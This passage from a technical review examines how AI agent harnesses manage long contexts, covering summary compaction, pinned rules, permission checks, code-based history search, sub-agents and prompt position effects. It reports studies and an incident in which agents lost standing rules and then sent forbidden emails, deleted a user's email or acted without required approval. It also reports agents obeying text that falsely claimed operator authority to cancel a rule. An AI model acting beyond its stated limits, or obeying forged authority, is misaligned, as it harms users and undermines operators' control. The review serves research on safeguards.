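Salle and colleagues' 81 percent and Wang and colleagues' 17 percent can both be right, because they measure different things. More than a third of the instructions in the real sessions were feature requests, which Wang and colleagues did not test. That can't explain the whole gap, because even the exclusions survived 63 percent of the time. Salle and colleagues also counted only instructions that still applied to the current task, whereas Wang and colleagues buried each rule under 100,000 tokens of other work. The 17 percent includes results from several small models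 and from two methods designed to keep almost nothing. The judging standards also differed, since Salle and colleagues counted a rule as kept if the summary clearly implied it.

Wang and colleagues also tested 126 rules that people had written in GitHub issues, using histories of agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of the rules, so artificial wording is not the reason for the earlier low figure. How often a rule survives depends heavily on the summarizing model, its prompt and the kind of session, so developers would have to measure it for their own harness.

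### From a lost rule to a broken one

A missing rule does harm only if the agent has occasion to break it and does so. The tests in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) always create that occasion. In one, the agent is told never to email anyone outside the company. It works on other things, the harness compacts the history, and the user asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. The table gives the violation rate over nine such tasks, each run three times per model and condition.

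| Model | Rule never given | Rule visible in full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

After compaction, the agents' behavior fell between how they behaved with the rule and how they behaved when never given it. Chen suggests that for DeepSeek, compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but the difference is 16 runs against 10 out of 27 and could be chance.

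Agents did not violate the rule when the compacted context still contained it, but violated it in 38 percent of cases when the rule was missing. Outsiders can also cause this loss deliberately, and the results include simulations of that.

Five of the nine tasks used rules that only one organization would have, such as a spending limit of $100 or a ban on emails in other languages. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 points. The other four tasks concerned behavior that models learn to avoid in training, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations rose by 6 points. A safety test that checks only whether an agent refuses obviously harmful requests would therefore miss most of this effect.

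Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five organization-specific tasks. Each cell below is the percentage of violations in 15 runs.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM's good record came mainly from its summaries. When it acted on DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in about half the runs. Average violation rates ranged from 9 to 60 percent depending on the summarizer, and from 29 to 55 percent depending on the acting model. Chen's conclusion that the summarizer drives the failure and the acting model does not therefore goes a little too far.

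The size of the effect also depends on Chen's tight limits on summary length. As the limit dropped from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent.

These results don't show whether compaction does harm even when it keeps the rules. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Missing Boundary* with five models on simulated office and server work. In one task, an agent prepares to roll back a faulty software release and must wait for the release owner's approval. The researchers chose four tasks with high failure rates and gave the agents either the full history, a summary that kept the limits or a summary that left them out, with 100 runs for each. The agents never crossed the limits with the full history or the summary that kept them, but did so in 87 runs with the summary that left them out. Compaction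 was therefore harmless here as long as the limits survived. The 87 percent figure doesn't measure how often real summaries omit limits, because the researchers removed them deliberately.

Over a larger set of six tasks, agents that had lost the limits broke them in 55 percent of runs where the environment offered a forbidden action that would work, and in none of the other runs. The second figure had to be zero because the researchers counted only actions that took effect, but it still suggests withholding tools that the task does not need as a practical safeguard. Pressure to finish quickly raised the rate of violations only moderately, from 49 percent to 61 percent.

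In ordinary work the forbidden action comes up less often. Salle and colleagues tracked their 269 instructions from real sessions after compaction. Half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again. Agents violated 7 of the 24 that did, compared with 26 of 137 instructions the summary had kept. On ProgramBench, agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6 percent of cases and a kept rule in 0.3 percent. Neither difference is statistically significant.

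In the real sessions, agents broke almost four times as many rules that were still in the summary as rules that had been dropped from it. On ProgramBench, 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before the first summary, so compaction did not cause those early violations. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found no unsafe proposals in 90 trials of a behavioural check, and treats a missing rule as a fault in the context that may or may not change what the agent does. The evidence fits a failure that is rare in routine work but likely when an agent loses a rule just before it matters, such as when it loses the instruction to wait but still has a list of emails to delete.

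### Keeping rules out of the summarizer's hands

The simplest remedy is to ask the summarizer to keep the rules. Wang and colleagues added this request to Anthropic's prompt and tested it on the chat histories, the hardest of their three settings. Retention rose from 1 to 25 percent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 percent with Qwen3-30B, but the summaries still left out most of the rules.

A harness can instead keep the first user message word for word. The training method in *RECAP* (2026) does this, and puts the summary and the latest step after the original task prompt. In Chen's tests, a compaction strategy that always kept the oldest turn had no violations, while one that kept only recent turns had a violation rate of 38 percent. Keeping the first message suits tasks that state all their rules at the start. It doesn't protect a rule that the user adds at step 20, and it also preserves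 any mistakes in the first message. The staff-dinner agent would see the original headcount of 40 after every compaction, whether or not the summary mentions the change to 46.

Pinning protects rules given at any point in the session. The harness stores each rule outside the history and reinserts its exact text after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, this reduced violations to zero with all seven models. The pinned text added only about 47 tokens to a history of tens of thousands. Agents with a pinned rule also completed 99 percent of similar but permitted requests, such as emailing someone inside the company, so pinning did not make them overcautious. The relevant rule still worked when Chen pinned 15 irrelevant ones beside it.

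Messages from the system's operator often have this protection already. Chen gave three models the same rule through different channels and then compacted the history. Violations did not rise when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. They rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when a tool had returned it. After the inbox incident, Yue's agent said it had saved the instruction to memory as a hard rule. Such a note helps only if the harness reloads it after each compaction.

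According to claudefa.st's *what survives compaction*, a third-party guide, Claude Code reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after compaction. But rules tied to particular folders enter the history only when the agent opens a matching file, so the summarizer compresses them with the rest of the history. A user who writes a folder-specific rule may think it is permanent when it isn't.

Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded agent histories under increasing pressure for space and got a similar result. Rules in protected positions survived. Rules stored as ordinary history disappeared, were weakened, or survived only because the harness exceeded its budget. The paper adds a third way to lose a rule, misbinding, in which the text survives but applies to the wrong thing. For the dinner agent, a weakened rule might read "be careful with deposits", and a misbound one might read "ask before paying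 the deposit at the first restaurant". Both summaries would pass a check that searches for the word "deposit".

Pinned rules also need guaranteed space. Santos-Grueiro calculates what is actually available as

$$B_{\text{effective}} = W - T_{\text{fixed}} - T_{\text{output}}$$

where $W$ is the context window, $T_{\text{fixed}}$ the tokens taken up by system text, tool definitions and the current request, and $T_{\text{output}}$ the space reserved for the model's reply. Before each call, the harness should check that every active rule fits in a reserved part of this budget. If one doesn't, the harness should stop instead of summarizing the rules or continuing without some of them. The paper proposes a more elaborate design as well, but treats exact copies plus this check as the standard that any such design must beat.

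### Checks outside the text

All of these methods still rely on the model to follow the instructions in its context, and in the inbox experiment the model sometimes deleted email right after a reminder. A permission check in the harness works even if the model ignores or loses an instruction. If the delete tool had required a click from the user, losing the instruction would have led to an unwanted confirmation prompt instead of a deletion.

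Claude Code users can set a boundary in the conversation or in a permission rule. If a user writes "don't push until I review", a classifier, a separate model that reviews actions, will block any action that matches the boundary. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that compaction can remove the message containing the boundary. A second model that reads the same shortened conversation can therefore miss the boundary too. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for a lasting guarantee. A "deny" rule blocks the action before the classifier sees it, and an "ask" rule requires the user's consent.

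Permission checks work only for rules that a program can recognize in a tool call. "Never delete email" is easy to enforce this way, "never spend more than 2,000 euros in total" requires a running total, and "check the primary source first" is close to impossible. Permission checks also wear out the people who answer them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The low rejection rate for individual requests may partly reflect that the requests are sensible. But asking for approval of every action can easily make clicking yes a habit, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

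### Recognizing, changing and retiring a rule

An operator can write a few rules to pin in advance, but users give instructions in passing, so Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to find them. It reads each user message as it arrives, with the preceding reply for reference, and adds any standing instruction to a list that the harness appends to every summary. The list contained the right rule in 90 to 95 percent of cases, and obedience on the two-answer questions rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent.

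The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the researchers by default introduced each rule with "For the rest of this session", which marks it as a standing instruction. The extractor is prompted to keep an instruction only if it would clearly still apply after a change of subject, and to ignore instructions that concern only the current task. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" was arguably about one inbox and one task, so an extractor that follows this prompt strictly might leave it out. Rules about actions were also the type that the extractor missed most often, in 12 percent of cases on average and 17 percent in chat. A looser prompt would catch more of them but would also pin passing remarks, and the retention score does not count wrongly pinned text.

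The extractor also reads only user messages, so it would miss a company policy that the agent had loaded from a document. Chen found that compaction puts those rules at risk too. Reading tool observations as well would let the extractor find such policies, but any web page could then add a rule. Developers would still need to decide which sources to trust to create rules, because pinning text does not determine this.

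Changing a rule is harder than adding one. Suppose the office manager later writes that deposits under 100 euros need no approval. The extractor compares new rules with the list only to avoid duplicates, and cannot replace an entry. The agent would then see both "ask before paying any deposit" and the exception, with no record of which came later. Pinning would also protect the outdated version as much as the current one.

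Many rules are meant to end. "Don't act until I tell you to" expires when the user says to go ahead. Wang and colleagues define a rule as lasting until someone revises or revokes it or its scope ends, but their extractor has no step for removing a rule that has ended. Once the manager has approved the deposit, the agent might keep asking for permission, or learn from the conversation that it can disregard pinned text. Chen's permitted requests don't test this, because the rule was still in force in all of them.

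A harness that can delete pinned rules must also check who is allowed to delete them. In Chen's tests, agents violated a pinned rule in 17 percent of runs when later text falsely claimed the operator's authority to cancel it. Labelling the rule as one that conversation could not override reduced this to 10 percent. Chen concludes that real changes to the rules need to come through a channel outside the model's text, such as a settings page.

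A harness would therefore need to store each pinned rule's wording along with who gave it, when, which actions and objects it covers, what ends it, and which earlier rule it replaces. Santos-Grueiro proposes structured records along these lines, so that a program can check actions against them. When two entries conflict, or a user asks why the agent refused something, the harness also has to find the original messages in order, which it cannot do if a summary has replaced them.

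## Keeping the full record outside the window

A harness can keep the complete history in storage and show the model only a small part of it. The original messages then remain available when two rules conflict or an old detail turns out to matter, so nobody has to guess at step 30 what the agent will need at step 90. CarryOn does this with a trained selector that chooses what to show. In most other systems, the agent has to fetch what it needs by searching, writing code or handing part of the work to another agent.

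### The comparison with a computer's memory

*MemGPT* (2023) introduced the idea of treating the prompt as a computer's main memory and everything stored outside it as the disk. Much of this work still uses that comparison. A computer's main memory is fast but small, so the operating system moves blocks of data, called pages, between it and a larger, slower disk. This lets a program use more main memory than the machine has.

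MemGPT's prompt has three parts. The first contains read-only instructions on how the memory works and which functions the model can call. The second is a fixed-size block of notes, which the model can change only through those functions. The third is a queue of recent messages. Other functions search the outside storage and bring the results into the prompt. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), MemGPT later became the agent platform Letta, and several newer systems borrow more from operating systems. HiAgent, for example, groups an agent's working memory by subgoal.

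The comparison fails when information is missing. When a program tries to access data that isn't in main memory, the processor detects this and the operating system fetches the page without any action by the program. Nothing comparable happens when a fact is missing from a prompt, so the model continues without it unless something triggers a search.

### Notes and progress files

The simplest outside storage is a file where the agent records its decisions, findings and next steps. The dinner agent's file might list the six rejected restaurants and the reason for each rejection. Some harnesses rely on stored notes at every step. InfiAgent, described in the survey *Work Agents* (2026), builds its context from a snapshot of the stored task state and a fixed number of recent actions, so the context doesn't grow with the length of the task.

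Notes have some advantages over summaries. The agent can write them while the details are still in its context, and later compactions don't rewrite the file as they do a summary. But the agent still has to guess what will matter, and a note can go out of date.

A file also has no effect until the agent loads it. That may be why Salle and colleagues saw no gain from saved histories, even though each summary included the file's location.

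### Searching the history with code

Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Context as an Environment*, present Scroll, a context manager that keeps every event and lets the agent write programs to search and process them. Their objection to summaries and extracted memories is that both fix what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. After step $t$, Scroll holds the session as

$$S_t = (L_t, P_t, V_t)$$

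$L_t$ is the harness's append-only, numbered log of all messages, tool calls and results. $P_t$ holds the full contents of those events, with large results in separate files. $V_t$ is the set of variables in a Python session that stays open between model calls. The model's code can read the log but not alter it. Whatever the code prints enters the working context, and everything else stays in the Python session.

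In the paper's example, the agent plans a trip in three rounds of code:

1. It searches for flights and driving routes, stores the full results in two variables, and prints a few rows of each.
2. It searches the log for the user's preferences. The search ranks events with BM25 and returns short previews with event numbers. Two of them show that the user wants economy seats and roads without tolls.
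3. It loads those two messages in full by their numbers, filters and sorts the variables to match, and prints the messages with the cheapest economy flight and the fastest toll-free route.

The long lists of flights and routes never enter the working context. The harness starts each call with a short listing of the variables so that the agent doesn't lose track of those lists.

The recent conversation still accumulates, so Scroll also limits the size of the working context. When the context exceeds that limit, the harness first replaces older tool results with pointers to the log. If that isn't enough, it replaces whole stretches of history with an index. Both steps leave the current turn, the most recent events and the newest tool results unchanged. The index consists of headlines that the model writes with each response, giving the task, what it has verified, its next action and a status.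 Older headlines shrink to a line each and merge into wider ranges, so with $k$ blocks per level and $n$ removals the index grows only in proportion to $k \log_k n$. With ten blocks per level, a thousand removals would leave roughly 30 blocks.

### What Scroll gained

The best-controlled test used LOCA, a benchmark in which agents use tools to work with growing amounts of data. Lin and colleagues ran four kinds of agent with the same model, Qwen3.8-Max, and the same tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at two environment sizes.

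| Agent | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes its history | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Removes old history and can search it | 88.0 | 66.7 |
| Calls tools through code (CodeAct) | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Scroll | 89.3 | 86.7 |

Being able to search the old history gave almost no advantage over a summary. Nearly all the benefit came from calling tools through code, because bulky results stayed in variables. The scores are all consistent with a set of 75 tasks, which would mean Scroll beat the CodeAct agent by a single task. The researchers ran each task once.

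The log matters more when the questions are about the past. BEAM consists of questions about chat histories of up to ten million tokens. At that size, Scroll scored 73.1 and the best published memory system scored 68.0, although the two used different models. Removing the Python session lowered Scroll's score by 7.3 points, and removing the index lowered it by 1.8. When the researchers replaced the original messages with summaries from the start, the score fell to 19.9. That result probably exaggerates the harm of condensing in general, since rival systems that also process the history in advance score as high as 68.0.

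Scroll did best on questions about facts that had changed, scoring 92.5 points against 45 to 75 for three rivals, because its log keeps the old and new values in order. It did worse than the best rival at summarizing long periods, scoring 70.5 against 91.9, because it had to assemble each overview from raw messages. The median question used about 105,000 input tokens, roughly 1 percent of the history.

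The method also depends on how well the model programs. With Scroll, Kimi K2.7 solved 32.0 percent of the tasks in the larger LOCA setting, and a small Qwen model solved 22.7 percent.

### Recursive Language Models

Scroll deals with a history that grows as the agent works. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, had applied the same idea to a long input that is there from the start, such as a thousand documents and a question about them. A recursive language model (RLM) is an ordinary model in a harness that works as follows:

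1. The harness stores the entire input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model only how long the input is, how it begins and how to access it.
2. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, search it or split it up. The code can call a language model on any piece, including inside a loop, and store the replies in new variables.
3. The harness runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of what it printed.
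4. The model writes more code, until it puts an answer in a variable that the harness returns to the user.

Ordinary agents can often call a sub-agent too, but they have to write out each request. A few lines of code with a loop can send thousands of requests, one for every line of the input. Code can also assemble an answer longer than the model could write in one reply. An earlier system, in *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), let one Python session start another for a subtask, passing down only arguments and getting back only an answer.

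The "depth" of an RLM is the number of levels of calls. At depth 0, the code can't call a model. At depth 1, it can call plain models, and at greater depths those models can be RLMs. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), the harness prompt offers separate functions for plain and recursive calls, and the harness cuts off printed output after about 20,000 characters.

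Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls made from code. Their benchmarks included CodeQA, which has questions about large code projects, and BrowseComp-Plus, where each answer is spread across several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model must sort a long list of questions by type and report totals. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must answer questions about pairs of entries in such a list.

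| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
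| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

### Why the compaction agent scored 70.5 and 0.1

The compaction agent reads the input in order and summarizes whenever its window is full. This suits BrowseComp-Plus because the agent knows the question from the start and only a few documents are relevant to it, so the agent can discard nearly everything it reads.

On OOLONG-Pairs, the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. If a summary kept half the entries, only about a quarter of the pairs would remain.

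The model fails here because it can't compare all the pairs in one pass. Lost information can't be the main cause, since the input is only 32,000 tokens long and GPT-5 accepts 272,000, so the agent probably never had to summarize anything. GPT-5 alone, with the full text in view, also scored 0.1. An RLM can divide up the work, using model calls to classify each entry by meaning and code to go through the pairs. Even at depth 0, where the code had to guess each entry's type from keywords, the RLM scored 43.9.

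The table also shows that an RLM isn't needed for finding a few facts in a huge collection, where OpenCode with the input in a file did slightly better than any of the RLMs. But OpenCode scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs, possibly because it had to write out its long answers itself.

RLMs cost about as much as the other methods on average, but some runs cost far more. Greater recursion depth helps only if the model rarely makes programming errors. Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2.

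*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other models, using one run of 20 questions per setting. On a simple search for one hidden item, DeepSeek V3.2 answered every question correctly on its own, 85 percent as an RLM of depth 1 and 70 percent at depth 2. The average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. In one run, the model was asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, but it ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. On OOLONG, Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6 alone to 60.0 at depth 1. DeepSeek's rose from 0 to 42.1, but Wang notes that it scored zero because its correct answers were in the wrong format. The samples are small, but the results fit the pattern that an RLM mostly adds delay and errors when the model can already do the task directly.

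### Sub-agents

A sub-agent also keeps material out of the main agent's context. It starts with an empty history, does part of the task and returns a result. Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, describe the exchange formally. If $m$ is the set of instructions for the subtask and $x$ is the main agent's request, the sub-agent begins with

$$z_0 = m \oplus x$$

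and the main agent receives only $r_T$, the sub-agent's last response.

Information can therefore go missing in both directions. Suppose the dinner agent sends a sub-agent to compare nine restaurants. If the request leaves out the new headcount of 46, the sub-agent can't get it from the conversation. If the sub-agent replies only that the third restaurant has a free room, the main agent doesn't learn that this came from a page last updated in January. In the code-search test by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, problems in this hand-off were the largest group of failures.

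Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested how much it helps to state what a sub-agent needs as input and what it returns. They took skills, which agents normally load into their own context, and ran them as sub-agents instead. Skills written by people rarely state either, and they worked as well or better when loaded into the main context. New versions that stated both worked better as sub-agents, especially with smaller models. For the strongest models, the largest single context shrank on more than 80 percent of tasks, but total token use rose because the main agent had to repeat information to the sub-agents. The researchers derived the new versions from successful runs on the same tasks, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar work.

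Another remedy is to let the sub-agent look up what the request leaves out. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), an agent whose window is full can hand the rest of the task to a sub-agent along with a reference to the full conversation, so nothing is lost in the transfer itself. Developers can also train models to delegate better, as *SearchSwarm* (2026) does with examples of when to split a task, how to define the parts and what to tell each sub-agent.

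### The dispute over multi-agent systems

In June 2025, two companies published seemingly opposite advice. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* describes a lead agent that sends several sub-agents to investigate different aspects of a question at once. Each sub-agent works in its own context window and returns the most important findings to the lead agent. According to ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, this system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal research tests. Anthropic's account persuaded Willison, who had been sceptical of such systems.

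The comparison doesn't show that separate contexts caused the gain. Arize's *Evaluating the hype* quotes Anthropic's estimate that a typical agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance, so a single agent using the same number of tokens might have achieved part of the gain.

Cognition's post *Don't Build Multi-Agents* argued for a single thread of work. Its author, Walden Yan, held that agents should share their full record of actions and not just individual messages, according to the guide *Cognition / Devin*. Every action reflects decisions that may not be written down, and a sub-agent that can't see those decisions may make different ones. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares splitting a task to a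 game of telephone. In its example, one agent draws the background for a clone of the game Flappy Bird and another draws the bird, and the two may not match.

The companies' advice conflicts less than it seems to, because they had different work in mind. Agents can read separate websites independently, but agents editing the same program have to agree on its design. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, pointed out this difference between reading and writing, according to Plushcap's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*. In April 2026, Cognition announced that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* summarizes Cognition's revised rule: extra agents can research or review, as long as only one agent writes.

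*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct later comparison. It tested eight models on 166 office and research tasks, both as single agents and with specialized sub-agents available. With sub-agents available, Qwen3.8-Max solved 10.2 percentage points more tasks but cost a dollar more per task. Kimi K3 improved by as much and cost less, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 solved fewer tasks and cost more. GPT-5.6 Sol used sub-agents on 93.5 percent of the tasks for which the researchers thought one agent was enough, and cost $4.20 more per task. All the models ran in Kimi Code, a harness from the maker of Kimi K3, which may have favored that model.

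The researchers also gave one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a prepared plan for when to delegate and to whom. On the tasks it delegated, it succeeded about as often as a single agent. Judging by the scores reported for the tasks it solved, it needed about 13 percent fewer sequential steps but cost roughly 3.2 times as much, so good delegation mainly saved time in this test.

A review of individual runs helps explain the mixed results. In 305 of the 625 cases where the sub-agent set-up did better, the main agent hadn't delegated anything, so the benefit came from the different prompt or from chance. In another 148, sub-agents kept bulky material out of the main context and made the task cheaper or faster. In more than half the cases where the set-up turned a success into a failure, a sub-agent had failed and its mistake carried over into the main agent's work.

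### Knowing that there is something to look for

With all these methods, the record can keep a fact in full and the agent can still fail to use it. In one BEAM test, a user asked Scroll how to map out the route for an upcoming trip. The user had said several times that they wanted to avoid tolls, and the log contained all of those messages. The agent took the question to be about mapping apps and ran 14 searches, none of which included "toll", "fee", "avoid" or "cost". One result mentioned a route that avoids tolls, but the agent didn't follow it up, and its answer, which recommended two apps, scored zero.

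An agent can also load the right material and still miss the answer by reading only part of it. When asked how a user's travel habits had changed over two and a half weeks, the agent loaded all 4,448 messages from the period into a variable, then read mainly the beginning and end of each conversation. It missed a new three-hour limit on daily driving because the messages about it were in the middle.

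Searching for contradicting evidence helps. Another user asked whether someone called Pamela had helped coordinate vendors at their events. The agent found messages suggesting she had, then searched for "didn't" and "never" and found the user's correction. Before answering, it also checked for a later reversal. Lin and colleagues report that the agent made this kind of check in successful runs and never in failed ones.

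The harness can also keep reminders in the window, such as Scroll's index of headlines. Without the index, Scroll's score for following the user's preferences dropped from 89.1 to 74.9, a much larger drop than in its overall score. The agent can see from a headline that a subject came up before, even if it would never have thought to search for it.

Standing instructions are the hardest case for systems that rely on lookup. An agent about to pay a deposit has little reason to search for a rule about deposits if nothing in its context indicates that one exists, so storing the rule in a log is no substitute for pinning it in the context.

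## Ordering: position effects and the cost of changing the prompt

Even when a harness pins the deposit rule, the rule's position in the prompt matters. A model may use the same sentence more or less reliably depending on where it appears. Providers also charge much less for the beginning of a prompt if it is identical to the beginning of one they recently processed, which favours putting stable text first and never changing it.

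### Facts at the beginning, middle and end

Liu and colleagues ran the classic study, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which models answered questions from a set of documents. Accuracy was highest when the relevant document was near the beginning or end and dropped significantly when it was in the middle. Later researchers traced this U-shaped curve to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs other tokens as it processes each one. According to *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), tokens at both ends receive a large share of attention whether or not they are relevant.

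Position effects change as the context fills up. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) measured input length as a share of each model's window. For inputs up to about half the window, the middle was consistently the weakest position. Closer to the limit, models did better the nearer the information was to the end. The typical step in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions stays well below half of a million-token window, but a harness that compacts only when the window is 90 percent full lets the agent reach the range where models use the oldest material less well.

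In short prompts, position may hardly matter. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on prompts of ten items, or about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. Putting the relevant items last instead of first raised accuracy by 0.022, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Putting them in the middle caused no detectable drop in accuracy, although the test could have missed a small one. An exploratory run with 30 items suggested that models do overlook relevant items in longer prompts.

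Some models favour the beginning of the context and others the end. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a finding that position makes only a marginal difference in practical retrieval, because the search also puts distracting passages in the favoured positions. So for search results, leaving out distracting passages probably matters more than ordering the good ones.

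### Where to put an instruction

In most of this research, a model looks up a single answer. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that a rule in a CLAUDE.md file applies all the time, so the U-shaped curve may not hold for it. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between an instruction's place in a list of ten and whether models followed it.

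However, the distance between instructions and the text they apply to can matter. In *MGAL* (2026), models filled in missing sentences in long documents and did better when the instructions were closer to the blank. An agent's equivalent of the blank is usually its next action, which comes at the end of the prompt.

Whether rules work better in the system prompt or in a user message depends on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models the same 160 rules in one place or the other, before an essay task. Moving the rules to the user message raised adherence by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. It lowered adherence by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. In four of the five models, placement had a larger effect than formatting.

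What an instruction asks for can matter more than where it appears. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed instructions about how to work 26 percent of the time when they appeared in a tool description and 65 percent when the researchers repeated them. But the content of the instruction explained 36 percent of the variation in compliance, and its placement explained only 9 percent. So moving an instruction that models tend to ignore may not help much.

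### When two instructions conflict

Position has much larger effects when a model has to choose between instructions. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *Position, Role or Label?* with 14 open-weight models, most of them with reasoning both on and off, for 26 configurations in all. In each of their 1,080 scenarios, no single reply can satisfy all the instructions. In one scenario, instructions from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each require a different style for field names. The researchers kept the wording fixed and varied where and how each instruction reached the model.

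When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23 and 63 percent, and models followed the later line more often in 16 of the 26 configurations. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the two lines about equally often when they were in separate messages.

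The system message protected the operator's policy less than its rank suggests. In all 24 Qwen configurations, when a policy in the system message at the start conflicted with a later instruction, the models usually followed the later instruction. The gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models in all 26 configurations followed the same policy more often when it was in a labelled user message at the start instead, by 6 to 49 points. At most 3 percent of the replies to two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged.

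These results affect how a harness should record changes. When the dinner agent's two headcounts, 40 and 46, are in separate messages, the model has a fair chance of using the newer one. If the harness copies both into one list of notes with the old figure on top, the model may well use the old one. The same applies to a list of pinned rules, where the later exception for small deposits would come below the stricter rule. A harness can avoid this by replacing the old entry, or at least stating which entry is newer.

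Laddha and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, and the conflicting instructions in their tests came with no explanation of the conflict. A note such as "changed from 40 to 46" gives the model more information than an instruction's position does.

### Repeating the plan near the end

If the end of the prompt is a good position, a harness can copy the agent's plan or rules there. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that does this because instructions at the start lose influence over a long session, even though they are still in the context. When a detector notices a problem, such as unfinished items on the to-do list, the harness adds a short reminder as a user message right before the next model call. Each reminder can appear only a limited number of times, such as twice for unfinished items and three times for recovering from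 an error.

Research on plans gives only partial support for this. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how much an early plan still affects a model's internal state. They had Llama 3.1 70B write a plan for household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and let it carry on. They then replayed the same actions and observations without the messages that contained the plan. Before each action, they compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes from the prompt, with the plan ($h_A$) and without it ($h_B$):

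$$1 - \cos(h_A, h_B)$$

The difference, averaged over 80 tasks, fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. This drop doesn't prove that the model forgot the plan, because the agent's later reasoning often restates parts of it, and the researchers replayed that reasoning in both versions. The two histories also differ in length. In a smaller test with Qwen3, the difference grew over time.

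Mehta and Datta then tested what happens when the harness removes old messages. Each method had 150 runs.

| What the agent sees | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| System prompt and the last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the pinned plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

The pinned plan and the reminders each recovered at most a small part of the loss, and differences of two or three points could easily be chance. They may have helped so little because a plan lists what to do but not what the agent has already done or where it found things, which would also explain why CarryOn's short record of progress mattered so much. A harness that repeats information near the end of the prompt should therefore include the current state of the task as well as the original plan. The experiment doesn't show whether repeating a plan helps an agent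 that still has its full history.

Repeating everything is also worse than choosing what to repeat. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses a second model to maintain a store of memories and decide before each call whether to remind the agent of something. Showing the agent the whole store every time was better than not using the second model, but scored 2.8 points lower on average than selective reminders.

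Repeating rules has better support, both in *The Compliance Gap* and in Wang and colleagues' tests of rules restated after compaction.

### What a provider can reuse

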